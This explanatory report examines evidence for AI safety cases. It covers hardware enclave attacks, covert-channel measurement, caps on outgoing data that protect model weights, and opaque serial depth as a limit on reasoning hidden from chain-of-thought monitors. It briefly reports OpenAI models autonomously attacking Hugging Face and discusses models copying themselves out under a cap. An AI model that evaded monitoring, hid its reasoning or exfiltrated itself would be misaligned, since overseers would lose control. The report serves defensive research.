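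In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Encrypting the memory hides less of its contents than users had assumed. Someone who can reach the wiring between the processor and the memory can observe the encrypted data, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that they could recognise data from its encrypted form if it had few possible values. The equipment for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

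TEE.fail extended the method to the newest type of server memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases it extracted the secret keys used for attestation, even from fully updated machines. With such keys, an attacker could also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips and run AI workloads outside any enclave. The attack requires physical access and control of the server's operating system, both of which a dishonest owner has.

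Unlike Meltdown, this weakness was already known. Keysight says manufacturers' threat models had excluded physical attacks throughout the nearly ten years they had been promoting enclaves. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope, and its announcement included no fix, so users have to make sure that nobody tampers with the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

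A safety case has to use the manufacturer's narrower claim, although Schneier is right that many customers expect more. An enclave can support an argument about a remote hacker or a careless administrator. It is much weaker evidence when the machine's owner is the adversary, for instance if one country wanted to verify what another was computing on its own AI chips.

### Closing channels and measuring what remains

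Defenders can still close or weaken many covert and side channels. Constant-time code keeps running time from depending on the key. Metal enclosures weaken radio emissions, and sound insulation muffles a machine. An operating system can stop programs from sharing the hardware that carries signals between them.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, tested this last approach on seL4, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs of security. They gave each program its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the operating system's core. They cleared the smaller caches whenever the processor switched programs, and made every switch last as long as the slowest one so that the length of a switch carried no information.

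To measure what remained, the team had one program send known signals and another try to detect them. Then they estimated how many bits the receiver learned from each signal. A finite sample can suggest a leak where none exists, so they also shuffled the results 100 times, which destroys any real connection, to see how large an estimate chance alone would produce. On an Intel processor they found, in thousandths of a bit per signal:

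| Hardware carrying the signal | Without protection | With protection | Largest value consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Record of recent branches | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Store of recent memory addresses | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Three of the four channels became indistinguishable from noise. The fourth shrank by a factor of about 50 but stayed open. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before a program requests it, and the leak fell to 6.4 when they disabled it. Most of the test programs ran less than 2% slower with their caches divided in this way.

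These measurements are strong evidence about the channels tested, and they can reveal a defect that the designers missed, as they did with the prefetcher. How much a measured leak matters still depends on the harm it could cause. One channel through the operating system originally carried 395 bits per second. Protection reduced it to 0.0006 bits per signal, which Ge and colleagues consider closed or negligible. If that remainder is a real leak, it amounts to about 0.3 bits per second at the original signalling rate. That is well within the 1985 limit, but it would still leak a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes.

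Ge and colleagues did not try to stop covert channels in a public cloud. They considered prevention impossible there because customers' programs can communicate with the outside world anyway. Likewise, an AI agent that leaves its test environment through an ordinary network connection does not need a covert channel.

### Why the list has to be complete

Suppose engineers know of n channels with capacities C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub>, and the channels do not interact. The total capacity is then

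C = C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + ... + C<sub>n</sub> + C<sub>unknown</sub>

and measurements say nothing about the last term. Before 2018, a careful engineer could have measured every recognised channel in an Intel server, found almost nothing, and still have missed the 503 kilobytes per second of Meltdown. The sum of the known channels is a limit on the total only if C<sub>unknown</sub> is zero, and no number of measurements of the other terms can establish that. Even the known terms may be too low, because a test uses one way of encoding the signals and an attacker may find a better one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that sampled data "can never prove that a leak does not exist".

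A mathematical proof can cover channels that nobody has thought of, as long as they lie within its model. The proofs for seL4 rule out every leak through stored data that the operating system tracks. They do not cover timing, or parts of the hardware that it does not track. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, set out to extend the proofs to timing. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses, so they reason about every location that a program might access. If all of these locations are in the program's own part of the memory, the exact order does not matter.

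Buckley and colleagues' theorem assumes that the hardware clears everything one program could leave behind for the next. An experimental processor has an instruction that does this. It needs only 0.4% more silicon and closes all the timing channels known on that processor, but a proof about the software still depends on the chip having no hidden memory that the instruction misses. The theorem also assumes a single processor core and excludes leaks through heat, power use, radio emissions and sound. Buckley and colleagues had not finished fitting it into the existing seL4 proofs.

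Tools that check programs for Spectre vulnerabilities have a similar weakness. *SPECTECTOR* (2018) describes a tool that can wrongly pass a program as secure if its model leaves out something an attacker can observe on a real processor.

The things that can carry information out of a building are easier to list than all the ways of producing a signal. Information has to leave on something physical, such as an electric current, light, radio waves, sound, heat, a person or an object. A sealed and shielded room with its own power supply could block or weaken nearly all of these, even if nobody knew which part of the processor was leaking. Engineers can measure how much the shielding weakens each carrier. The shielding is an engineered cap, which fails if somebody leaves a door open or runs a new cable through the wall.

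Even a perfectly shielded room has to let out the results of the computer inside. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine a program's bill in advance, so that the program couldn't use the bill to leak information. This remedy doesn't work for an AI model's answers, because people use the model to get answers they can't determine in advance. The model can therefore always hide something in its answers, and the remaining protection is to limit how much it sends.

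## Limits on outgoing data that protect model weights

Limiting how much data a computer can send can help protect model weights because they are so large, though it does little for something as short as an encryption key. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of the most capable models at terabytes and expected them to keep growing. A typical written answer from such a model takes up a few kilobytes. A company can therefore give a building an outgoing connection that is fast enough for the answers but far too slow to send the weights out quickly, even if a thief has taken over every computer inside.

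### How long a copy takes

If a thief needs S bits, and all the routes out of the building together carry R bits per second, the theft takes at least

t = S / R

One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At 1 megabit per second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home broadband, it takes about 22 hours. The 1-megabit link could still carry about 40 answers of 500 words every second.

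The calculation requires no knowledge of the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

Slow leaks also matter less for weights than for a key. A covert channel would have to carry about 250,000 bits per second to take out a terabyte within a year, which is 2,500 times the rate that the US Defense Department called high in 1985. A safety case for weights therefore only has to rule out fast unlisted channels, rather than nearly every unlisted channel as it would for a key.

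### What the calculation assumes

The division is certain, but R and S both stand for claims about the real world.

R has to cover every route by which data can leave. A network cable with a low maximum speed is an engineered cap, but it doesn't limit data that leaves through a forgotten maintenance connection or on a hard drive carried out in a pocket. If a company keeps copies of the weights at ten sites, the ten caps add up. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected area that continually tries to reach the internet, and having a team search for other ways out. As with covert channels, passing such tests doesn't prove that no route remains.

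S is the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful, which may be much smaller than the file. It is a capability estimate, and research on model compression can inform it. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. A tenfold reduction shortens the 93 days to about 9 and the 22 hours to about 2. RAND also doubts that a very small part of the weights, such as 1%, would be much use to a thief, but warns that this assessment may change.

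The safety case then has to say how slow is slow enough. One answer is that the theft must take longer than the defenders need to notice it and stop it:

S / R > time to detect + time to respond

At 100 megabits per second, a security team that takes a weekend to notice the theft is too late. A limit could also work without detection, if it made the theft take longer than the weights remain worth stealing. How long that is depends on the harm. A competitor has little use for a copy that takes ten years to arrive, but someone who wants help making a weapon could still use an old model if it was already capable of helping when the theft began.

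### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 should stop the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

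Caps on output first appear at SL3, as one of several ways to let researchers run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. At SL4, every continuous connection must have a cap built into the hardware, for example a cable that can't carry more than the cap allows. RAND gives 5% a year as an example and says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

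One option RAND gives for SL5 is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network by any means, including drives and paper. For models that serve users, RAND instead proposes tamperproof devices that can run a model but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device.

RAND's examples have very different effects on a one-terabyte model:

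| Example | Data out per year | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server that sends at most 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 gigabytes | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers who may each take out 1 gigabyte a month | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 gigabytes | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |

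For a model of this size, the examples are inconsistent. If all 50 researchers used their full allowance, 60% of the weights could leave in a year, far more than the suggested 1%. The SL5 allowance also looks looser than the SL4 one, partly because it includes drives and documents, and several people have to review and approve anything that leaves. SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the cap on continuous connections still applies, but reviewers are the main protection against theft by drive. Without them, a thief using all 50 allowances could take the weights in 20 months, or in two months with a smaller copy. A developer who wants to rely on a cap should therefore calculate the time for its own model and not just cite a security level.

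### Anthropic's first controls

Anthropic introduced caps on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes the caps among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Anthropic called the caps "preliminary" and "experimental".

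Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that it would be very difficult for an attacker to take the weights before anybody noticed, even after seriously compromising its systems in other ways. It did not claim that the caps already made theft infeasible. This is the version of the argument that depends on detection. Unusual bandwidth use would reveal the attempt, and security systems could then block the traffic. Anthropic reported that setting the caps had already improved its staff's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because they had to find out what data was leaving and why.

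The new protections as a whole were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. State hackers who target Anthropic specifically were out of scope, as were employees with that access. Anthropic gave no figure for the cap and said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its security controls. An exception for one fast connection could raise R by more than all the other limits lower it. The 2025 disclosure is therefore evidence that theft had become harder, but it doesn't support any particular number of days. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks, and that the caps were a step in that direction.

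Anthropic has since published a Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, which also covers how it protects model weights, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, has made a more demanding proposal. Its first draft, published in March 2026, is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes defences against an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not mean that either company endorses it.

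In the draft, a company's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. According to Thiergart and colleagues, this cap would prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detected the attempt. This claim is stronger than Anthropic's because it doesn't depend on how quickly an attempt is detected. But it can't be checked yet, because the draft leaves companies to set the limits according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

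Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. The assumption suits their main use case, a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research, because much of that work can stay inside the enclave. The company can also reduce what has to leave, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries of results. A model in the enclave could write a brief plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could carry it out.

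The assumption is much less safe for a popular public service. Suppose a model gives a billion answers a day, each about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) long. At 17 bits per token, the answers total about 1.5 terabytes. If the weights take up one terabyte, the company has to send out more data every day than a thief would need to steal them.

### Compressing the answers to lower the cap

A company can lower the cap without turning users away if it makes the answers smaller. If the uncompressed answers need V bits per second and compression reduces them to a fraction c of their size, the cap can be cV. The theft then takes

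t = S / (cV)

so halving c doubles the time. The cap doesn't depend on the compression software being secure. If that software fails, legitimate answers are delayed, but the hardware still lets nothing through faster.

Rinberg and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested how far the answers could be compressed. Their first method preserves the text exactly. The sender and the receiver run the same language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. Tokens that the model assigns a higher probability need fewer bits. A token with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. On real chatbot conversations, an ordinary open model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Small add-ons trained on particular topics halved this to 9%, or 10% when software had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone. By the same measure,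 the common compression program gzip reached 77%.

Users usually want a good answer rather than one particular wording, so Rinberg and colleagues also asked the model to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible before compressing them. On competition mathematics, this reduced the solutions to 3.4–3.9% of their original size, compared with 7.3% for a single solution compressed without rewriting.

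The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area attempts a problem and prepares ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A larger model inside answers them, and the small model revises its work. The large model can run its own copy of the small one to reproduce the questions, so only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the protected area.

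For the service with a billion answers a day, the methods would have these effects if they worked as well as in the tests:

| How the answers leave | Data per day | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1.5 terabytes | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Compressed exactly, to 10% | 150 gigabytes | 7 days | 16 hours |
| Rewritten briefly and compressed, to 3.4% | 50 gigabytes | 20 days | 2 days |
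| Ten yes-or-no answers each | 1.25 gigabytes | 2.2 years | 80 days |

These times assume that a thief can use all of the service's outgoing capacity. A large service has many data centres, and a thief confined to one would need longer. Even so, exact compression gives a busy service only modest extra time, while the ten-bit method would change the argument completely.

The evidence for the ten-bit method is the weakest. Rinberg and colleagues tested a small model, Claude Haiku, on problems that it had got wrong and a larger Claude model had got right. After receiving ten answers from the largest model, Opus, Haiku solved between 7% and 38% of these problems on harder tests and between 23% and 72% on easier ones, though the 72% comes from only 12 problems.

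Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Haiku solved 23% of school mathematics problems with answers from Opus and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a hard mathematics competition, it did slightly better without Opus. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do for a real user's question. The ten bits therefore transferred less of Opus's ability than the main figures suggest. Nobody has shown that the method works for advice or creative writing.

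The exact method requires both computers to make identical predictions, and tiny differences in their arithmetic can make the text unreadable. Compression also helps anyone misusing access to the model, because more text fits under the same cap. Defenders still gain, because compression doesn't shrink the weights as much as it shrinks the text.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter caps on outgoing data for more capable models. The most capable would send only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which would write the full replies. They acknowledge that this helps little if the theft of the weaker model would also be too dangerous.

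### Secrets that fit under the cap

A cap protects the weights because they are large, so it does not protect valuable information that is small. The most important example is knowledge of how to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, says such ideas lack a natural "size defense". Its example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which someone could have given away in an overheard phone call. At 1 megabit per second, sending a page of text takes about a fortieth of a second, and sending a training program of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, would take 16 seconds.

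A thief can run stolen weights immediately, while using a stolen idea for a better algorithm takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. But the idea can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. They recommend dividing such knowledge among separate groups of staff, so that few people know all of it. A safety case that aims to stop a rival from catching up therefore needs more than a cap on outgoing data, since the rival may prefer the ideas to the weights.

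Encryption can also reduce the amount of data an attacker has to steal, because someone who has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key. The draft SL5 standard allows transfers too large for the cap to be made on encrypted drives, so their protection depends on the encryption and on where the key is. Thiergart and colleagues require the AI chips in an enclave to store their keys in protected hardware that the rest of the computer can't read.

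A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The cap is designed to let answers through, so a company has to look for distillation in other ways, such as watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

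The cap also applies to an AI system that tries to copy itself to another computer, because the copy needs the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count this among the threats, although their first draft has no measures specifically for it. A cap can support the claim that the model has not escaped, but it doesn't stop the model from doing harm from where it is, for example by sending a short harmful command.

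### What the caps cost

Companies sometimes want to train one model at several sites, and a cap makes this very difficult. In the usual method, each site calculates a correction for every weight, and the sites then combine their corrections. One full set of corrections is about as large as the weights themselves, so a link that is too slow for a thief is also too slow for training. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange of one terabyte would take 93 days. (Proposals to limit the links between chips use the same dependence deliberately, to prevent large training runs.)

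The draft SL5 standard requires each enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A courier carrying a one-terabyte drive every day would transfer an average of 93 megabits per second, much more than the capped link, but the sites could combine their work only once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention such daily exchanges as a speculative possibility for one type of training. They accept that their rules may make training across sites infeasible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to allow it.

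Running a trained model under such protection also has drawbacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only, and formal proofs for its most critical parts. RAND says companies could build these centres with existing technology. But because the centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

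The experts whom RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt that work. Either view can be right, depending on the company. An isolated research site that sends out a few gigabytes a month can accept a cap low enough to make stealing the weights take decades, but a public service that gives a billion answers a day can't, unless it changes how it sends them.

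## How much a language model can compute before writing its reasoning down

A company can reduce the data leaving a protected building by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The reasoning is still worth keeping inside the building, because people can read it to see what the model is working on. Most leading language models write out their steps before they answer, in text called the chain of thought, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, according to a policy expert interviewed in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026).

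Monitoring works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. One argument that it must appear there is that a model's design limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out before it writes the next word, so a longer calculation has to go through the text. The limit is real, but its value to a safety case depends on which parts of the model people can read and on how many steps the harm requires.

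### Why long calculations go through the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the text as a list of numbers and passes it through a fixed stack of perhaps 60 layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using what the layer below produced for that token and for earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack and forwards along the text, but not back down. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

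A language model's last layer can pass results back to its first layer only through the tokens the model writes. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Suppose a model is given a long list of shuffles of five cups and asked where each cup ends up. If it writes down the cups' positions after every shuffle, each step is easy however long the list is, but if it has to answer immediately, it must work through the whole list in a single pass.

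### Circuit depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates that each perform a simple operation on one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers would be a crude measure, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer.

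Depth is the number of steps in a calculation that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then one, so the depth is only 3. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log<sub>2</sub> n, rounded up. If each of seven steps needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut, the depth is 7. With a separate processor for every gate, the depth is the time the calculation takes. A transformer can do a huge amount of parallel work on each pass, but only a limited amount of serial work.

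The depth of a neural network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being vastly larger than the network. Without this size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a gigantic table could list the right output for every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any such circuit gives an upper bound on the depth. An upper bound is conservative for a safety case because it cannot underestimate the true depth.

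Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the longest stretch of computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these points are the input and output tokens.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

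- In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so each neuron does one multiplication and one replacement, a depth of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs at once (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and does the replacement (1), a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs (1) and adds the products (2), a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 24 multiplications.

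Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 3 models. At the longest text each model accepts, the upper bound is 4,490 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. For a text of T tokens, the bound for the largest model is

11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 to the depth.

### Designs that compute more between words

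A transformer's depth grows slowly because its layers have to pass information through the written tokens. Other designs have additional ways to pass it on. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a calculation can continue through the whole text without being written down. Meta's experimental COCONUT feeds the numbers from its last layer back into the first without turning them into a word.

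The table shows how depth grows with the number of layers L, the text length T in tokens, and the length D of the list of numbers for each token. The example uses L = 60, T = 131,072 and D = 4,096, and leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
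| Reasoning in hidden states for 1,000 steps | 1,000 × L (log T + log D) | 1.74 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No bound from L, T and D | None |

Some designs that run recurrently do not belong in the second row. Depth is a property of the function, and some functions have a shallower circuit than the program that normally computes them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mamba, which usually passes a hidden state from token to token. A mathematically equivalent calculation does most of that work in parallel, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

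Opaque serial depth is a mathematical bound on one particular system, not a law of nature that constrains all AI. It depends on the design developers choose, so the next model may have a much higher bound.

### DiffusionGemma and the choice of what counts as readable

In June 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma, a language model that revises a whole block of tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It starts with random tokens and revises the block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. People can read the tokens, but by default they can't read the numbers.

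Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the upper bound with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between revisions:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the comparable ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
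| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. The ratios are more reliable than the individual figures. The same software gives a bound of only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, so some of the difference between models may come from how closely the software's circuit matches the best circuit.

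To find out which assumption is right, Engels and colleagues let DiffusionGemma pass on only the tokens that it gave a probability above 3%. Its scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science did not fall. They then examined these tokens in 800 conversations. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near that position. The lists of numbers were therefore mostly guesses at the final text.

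This is good evidence for the lower figure of 23,571, with two reservations. First, up to 15% of the tokens in the early revisions had no such explanation. Second, the figure strictly applies to a model that passes on only the likely tokens, whereas the normal version passes on everything. A developer who wanted to rely on the figure could run the restricted version, apparently with little downside.

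Readable snapshots also don't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. It initially put 9, then filled in the reasoning further down and changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the final text would miss the 3 that those terms depended on.

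DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on standard tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's output. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how Google trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavy training for correct answers could make a later model's intermediate states much harder to read. A safety case would therefore need new test results for every new version.

### A rule that developers can apply before training

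Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a measure that a company could calculate before it decided to train a model. They published a first version in September 2026. Their definition replaces the judgement about readability with rules about the design and the training. A point in the computation counts as readable only if:

- the model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images;
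- it can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training;
- developers have not altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data;
- training does not adjust the model by passing corrections backwards through the tokens, as it does through the hidden layers.

Under these rules DiffusionGemma has a high depth, because the lists of numbers it passes on are not tokens. Sheffield and colleagues know of the DeepMind results, but they doubt that methods for interpreting a model's internal numbers can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect such methods to work less well on larger models. Their caution makes sense when deciding which kind of model to build next, but the DeepMind experiments are better evidence for a safety case about DiffusionGemma because they tested that model.

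The rules also count text as readable even if later training has garbled it, because a company could not know in advance that this would happen. A low depth under this definition therefore shows that the reasoning went through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, but people may no longer be able to understand it.

The redefinition also lowers the calculated depth. Sheffield and colleagues allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several. Their bound on the depth of the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for it. A depth is hard to interpret without the counting rules, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report it as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model.

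They calculate that no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that ordinary growth in transformers raises depth by about 22% a year, which would double it every three to four years. A switch to reasoning in hidden states could raise it a thousandfold at once.

The measure can also give a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two long normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers, which together add 12,200 to its depth. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it cannot carry out dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

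### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer, which sends a token's numbers through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a word. According to Kahn, studies have found that this can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. But the model produces no text between loops. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all.

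OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's looping is not much of a concern in itself. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers does. A 60-layer stack that runs twice is about as deep as a 120-layer stack that runs once.

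The statement is useful, but it doesn't provide a number for a safety case, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design and outsiders can't calculate the depth that Pachocki used for comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would have taken several years at the usual rate of growth.

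A looped model's depth may also be easy to change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said the statement would still be true if Astra had a depth "dial" that was merely set low. An ordinary transformer has no such depth setting. Huginn, an experimental looped model, ran at up to 64 loops. The article also notes that larger looped models have used fewer loops, and that the largest one published by July 2026 used two, so very deep looping may not be worthwhile.

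Pachocki also did not specify whether the figure covers the computation behind one token or a whole answer. In most looped models this makes no difference. But in some designs, the early loops for a new token can read what the late loops stored for earlier tokens. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops. Nothing public indicates that Astra works this way, but a safety case would have to rule it out.

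### How much fits into a single pass

If a developer has established that a model's computation before it writes its reasoning down has low depth, the safety case then depends on the claim that such a shallow computation cannot cause the harm. Supporting that claim requires some idea of what shallow computations can do.

A language model can compute a good deal before writing its reasoning down. Researchers have shown that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which contains problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates take any number of inputs and can count them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that this class includes multiplication, division and sorting. Transformers that write out steps can solve problems in classes that theorists believe to be significantly more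 powerful, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question, the model's accuracy can be no higher than the best a shallow circuit could achieve on the same task. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained. The paper tests the theorem on a version of the cup problem in which each shuffle is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that wrote down each position solved lists of 8 to 128 shuffles, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what the transformers had written.

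The theorem does not establish how well shallow circuits can do on a given task. For the cup problem, the conclusion that they can only guess depends on the conjecture that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class that contains the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this conjecture as widely believed but unproven. If it is false, shallow circuits of reasonable size could solve the same problems as deeper ones, as *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) explains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result closer to the safety concern, that shallow circuits cannot solve a general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. That result also depends on conjectures, as cryptography does.

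Some limits have been proved without relying on unproven conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with proving the first such limits in 2024 for multi-layer transformers of the kind used as language models.

A bigger difficulty for safety cases is that these theorems mostly describe what happens as problems grow without limit, while a real model and the problems it is given have fixed sizes. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, just as numbers can in a sum, so finding the effect of 128 shuffles takes only seven rounds. A model that completed one round per layer could in principle combine 2<sup>60</sup> shuffles in 60 layers, far more than it could ever read. The theorem would be true of this model, but the model could still solve any list that people could give it.

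The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his summary of their view that bounding a circuit's depth achieves little unless the bound is very low. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The article interprets this as hundreds of layers, more than current models have, but his point applies to any bound that nobody has compared with the depth a harmful task needs.

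Experiments give a better idea of what real models do in one pass. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of openly available reasoning models, accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, so these models clearly relied on their written steps. But nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on such problems, so a differently trained model might solve them without the text.

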